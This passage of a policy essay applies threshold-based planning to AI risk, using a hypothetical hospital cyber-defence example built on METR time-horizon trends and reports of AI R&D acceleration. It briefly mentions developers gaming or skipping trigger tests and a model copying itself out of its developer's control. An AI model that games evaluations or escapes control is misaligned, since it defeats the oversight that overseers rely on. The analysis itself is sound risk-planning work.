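With an 18-month lead time, the hospitals have to act when the horizon reaches 1/71, 1/23 or 1/6 of the failure level, depending on how fast it doubles. If they wait until 27 hours and the horizon doubles every 89 days, it reaches the failure level of 160 hours in seven and a half months, and the defence is more than ten months late. If they act at 2.2 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, the defence is ready about 25 months before it is needed.

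They can weigh these mistakes without choosing a rate. Suppose an idle month counts as a loss of 1 and a month without protection as a loss of 20. The total loss is then about 25 for acting too early and about 210 for acting too late. If only the fastest and slowest rates are possible, acting early is better when the fastest rate has a probability above 25 ÷ (25 + 210), or about 11%.

Shortening the lead time helps even more. If the hospitals could install the defence in six months, the highest trigger would be a little over twice the lowest instead of twelve times, and they would have much less reason to argue about the rate.

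### What the measure can bear

Shorter lead times put the trigger at higher readings, which are the hardest to trust. In May 2026 METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had. Its November update, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to the paper's full title, capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

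Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore pass through that range quickly. If the hospitals' defences failed at a horizon of 3 hours instead of 160, the triggers would be about 2.5, 8 and 30 minutes, all within that range, so they would give little warning.

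Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI ability has no unit that always represents the same improvement, the way a degree always represents the same change in temperature. The fraction 1/71 therefore applies to METR's tasks, and it doesn't mean that a model has a seventy-first of the ability needed to break into a hospital.

The growth rate of time horizons is known more reliably than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one and doubles every four months, the hospitals lose nearly five months of warning. They would lose none if they had set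 the failure level with the same error, because the two errors would cancel.

### The four premises applied to AI

One argument for starting with the plan in climate adaptation was that forecasts disagree about the conditions that determine which option is best. Forecasts of AGI also disagree, but some decisions are the same whichever forecast is right. A government that needs staff who can test AI models should hire them whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2047.

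The hypothetical hospitals don't have to determine which growth rate is correct either. METR's highest time-horizon measurements had reached about 16 hours by May 2026, already past the triggers for the two faster rates. At the slowest rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to the 27-hour trigger in about five months, so the hospitals would act by the end of the year under all three rates.

Choosing the wrong measure is a greater risk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That implies a horizon of roughly three hours on real work, which is above the 2.2-hour trigger but below the other two. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate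 what AI can do in practice. However, attackers' work may resemble METR's tasks more than it resembles research, because a break-in either works or doesn't.

Another premise was that better models won't settle the disagreement before a decision has to be made. This premise is much weaker for AI than for climate, because climate modellers wait decades to check a projection, while a forecast of next year's AI test scores can be checked within a year. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction, underestimated AI progress. By the second year, the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

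Sarma and colleagues want regular contests on questions that resolve in 6 to 24 months, roughly the hospitals' lead time. A few years of results would give planners the measure of forecasting skill that climate modellers lack. The contests wouldn't settle the date of AGI, because that question resolves only once.

Forecasters may also keep predicting poorly at the turning points that matter most. In the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up its own development by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

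The hardest premise to carry over is that analysts can find where a plan fails without knowing the odds. No one has a simulator of a country's hospitals under AI attack, or of its labour market, that is as trusted as the model of Boston's reservoirs. Analysts also have little data on past variation. The Great Lakes team generated its artificial droughts from 109 years of water supply records, whereas METR's series begins in 2019 and has mostly gone up.

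For a narrow enough system, such as the earlier example of a hospital's software, analysts can still draw a response surface, here for the average number of flaws open at once. Suppose the security team can guard no more than five open flaws at a time:

| New flaws found per month | Open flaws, 15-day repairs | Open flaws, 3-day repairs | Open flaws, 1-day repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.3 |
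| 40 | 20 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 160 | 80 | 16 | 5.3 |

The defence fails above 10 new flaws a month with 15-day repairs, above 50 with 3-day repairs, and above 150 with 1-day repairs. The hospital can use these thresholds to compare investments in faster repairs without taking a view on AGI. But nobody knows how many flaws a month correspond to a given test score, so the surface can't yet be connected to a trigger. The averages also treat all flaws alike, although one bad flaw can be enough to make the defence fail.

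The last premise was that judging whether a probability is above or below its break-even point is easier than giving a full distribution. It holds for the hospitals, since few people who have read METR's estimates would put the chance of the fast rate below 11%. It fails for AI catastrophes, as it does for rare climate disasters, and Sarma and colleagues warn that planners can then justify almost any precaution by pointing to the worst case. The downsides of acting early are easy to overlook, because they include rules that favour large companies and research that nobody starts.

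### Rivals, surprises and short warning

AI developers could choose to slow their own progress while defences are built, whereas a town can't slow the drying of its river while it builds storage. If every leading developer paused for six months while the hospitals built their defence, the horizon would grow for only 12 of the 18 months. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger would rise from 7 hours to 20.

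Such a pause helps only if every leading developer joins it. Attackers, unlike floods, also react to defenses, so a hacker will look for a hospital that hasn't finished its security repairs.

Published targets can also change what they measure. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chip makers came to treat as a schedule. A developer might likewise train a model to do well on the trigger test, or avoid running the test when a high score would bring burdensome duties.

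Some failures will come from conditions that nobody thought to include. Mengesha mentions a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, and a cyberattack that spreads to the safety systems of a biology laboratory. Developers' policies have no explicit triggers for such cases. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that in complex, tightly linked systems small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable. This is a good argument for general resilience. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week has some protection whether the cause is an AI attack, a software fault or a power cut.

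Warning times can also be very short, as Anthropic found in 2026. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By that point, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity inside its AI development. In August it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

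METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the findings of researchers who spent 11 weeks inside the company. Their best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the company had already crossed its threshold. If so, any safeguard that took more than about three months to build would have been late unless Anthropic had begun it before August.

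It is uncertain whether the threshold has been crossed, because the range includes speeds well below two and the estimate covers only well-defined tasks, where gains are easiest to measure. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7 because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Planners outside the company can see only released models. If those are four months behind the best internal ones, the hospitals' effective lead time is 22 months, and with a four-month doubling time the trigger drops from 1/23 of the failure level to 1/45.

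Acceleration would lower the trigger further. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through the 18 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of 108, and the trigger would be an hour and a half.

### The case for thresholds

The strongest reason to start from thresholds is that forecast dates change faster than plans can. The median survey forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved by 13 years between one survey and the next. A strategy tied to that date would have needed rewriting, but the hospital that compared repair times would not have had to change its answer.

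People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can also agree on much of the work. A hospital director who expects it in 2028 and one who expects it in 2060 can both see that 15-day repairs fail above 10 new flaws a month, ask how long each remedy takes, and spend money on shortening that time. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, puts the chance of superintelligence in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. It rejects plans that assume superintelligence will come later, and plans that depend on it coming in 2027 and have no fallback if progress is slower.

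### The case for forecasting

The hospitals' triggers differ by a factor of twelve only because of the growth rate. A planner who refuses to forecast that rate still has to assume a value for it, and she will probably use an old one.

The lead-time rule also stops working when the remedy takes years. Sarma and colleagues point out that larger unemployment insurance and retraining programmes need years of legislative and administrative work. With a five-year lead time, the horizon would grow about 380-fold at the slowest rate and more than 32,000-fold at a four-month doubling. No test could detect a trigger set at such a small fraction of the failure level, so governments would have to act on a forecast or choose measures that are worth having in any case.

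Forecasts can also help people compare actions. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as how AI progress would differ with and without a given investment or agreement. An analyst who treats AI progress only as an outside stressor would not make this comparison, although developers and governments have some control over that progress.

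The hospitals can work out what better forecasting is worth to them. Suppose they think the fastest and slowest rates equally likely. They should act at the early trigger, which gives the defence an even chance of standing idle for 25 months, or an expected 12.5 idle months. A perfect forecast of the rate would remove that idle time, so it is worth up to 12.5 idle months. Cutting the lead time to six months, with no forecast, would reduce the expected idle time to about 4 months. The hospitals should therefore invest in faster installation first if it is cheap. Forecasting is the better investment where nobody can make the remedy arrive much sooner, as with new laws.
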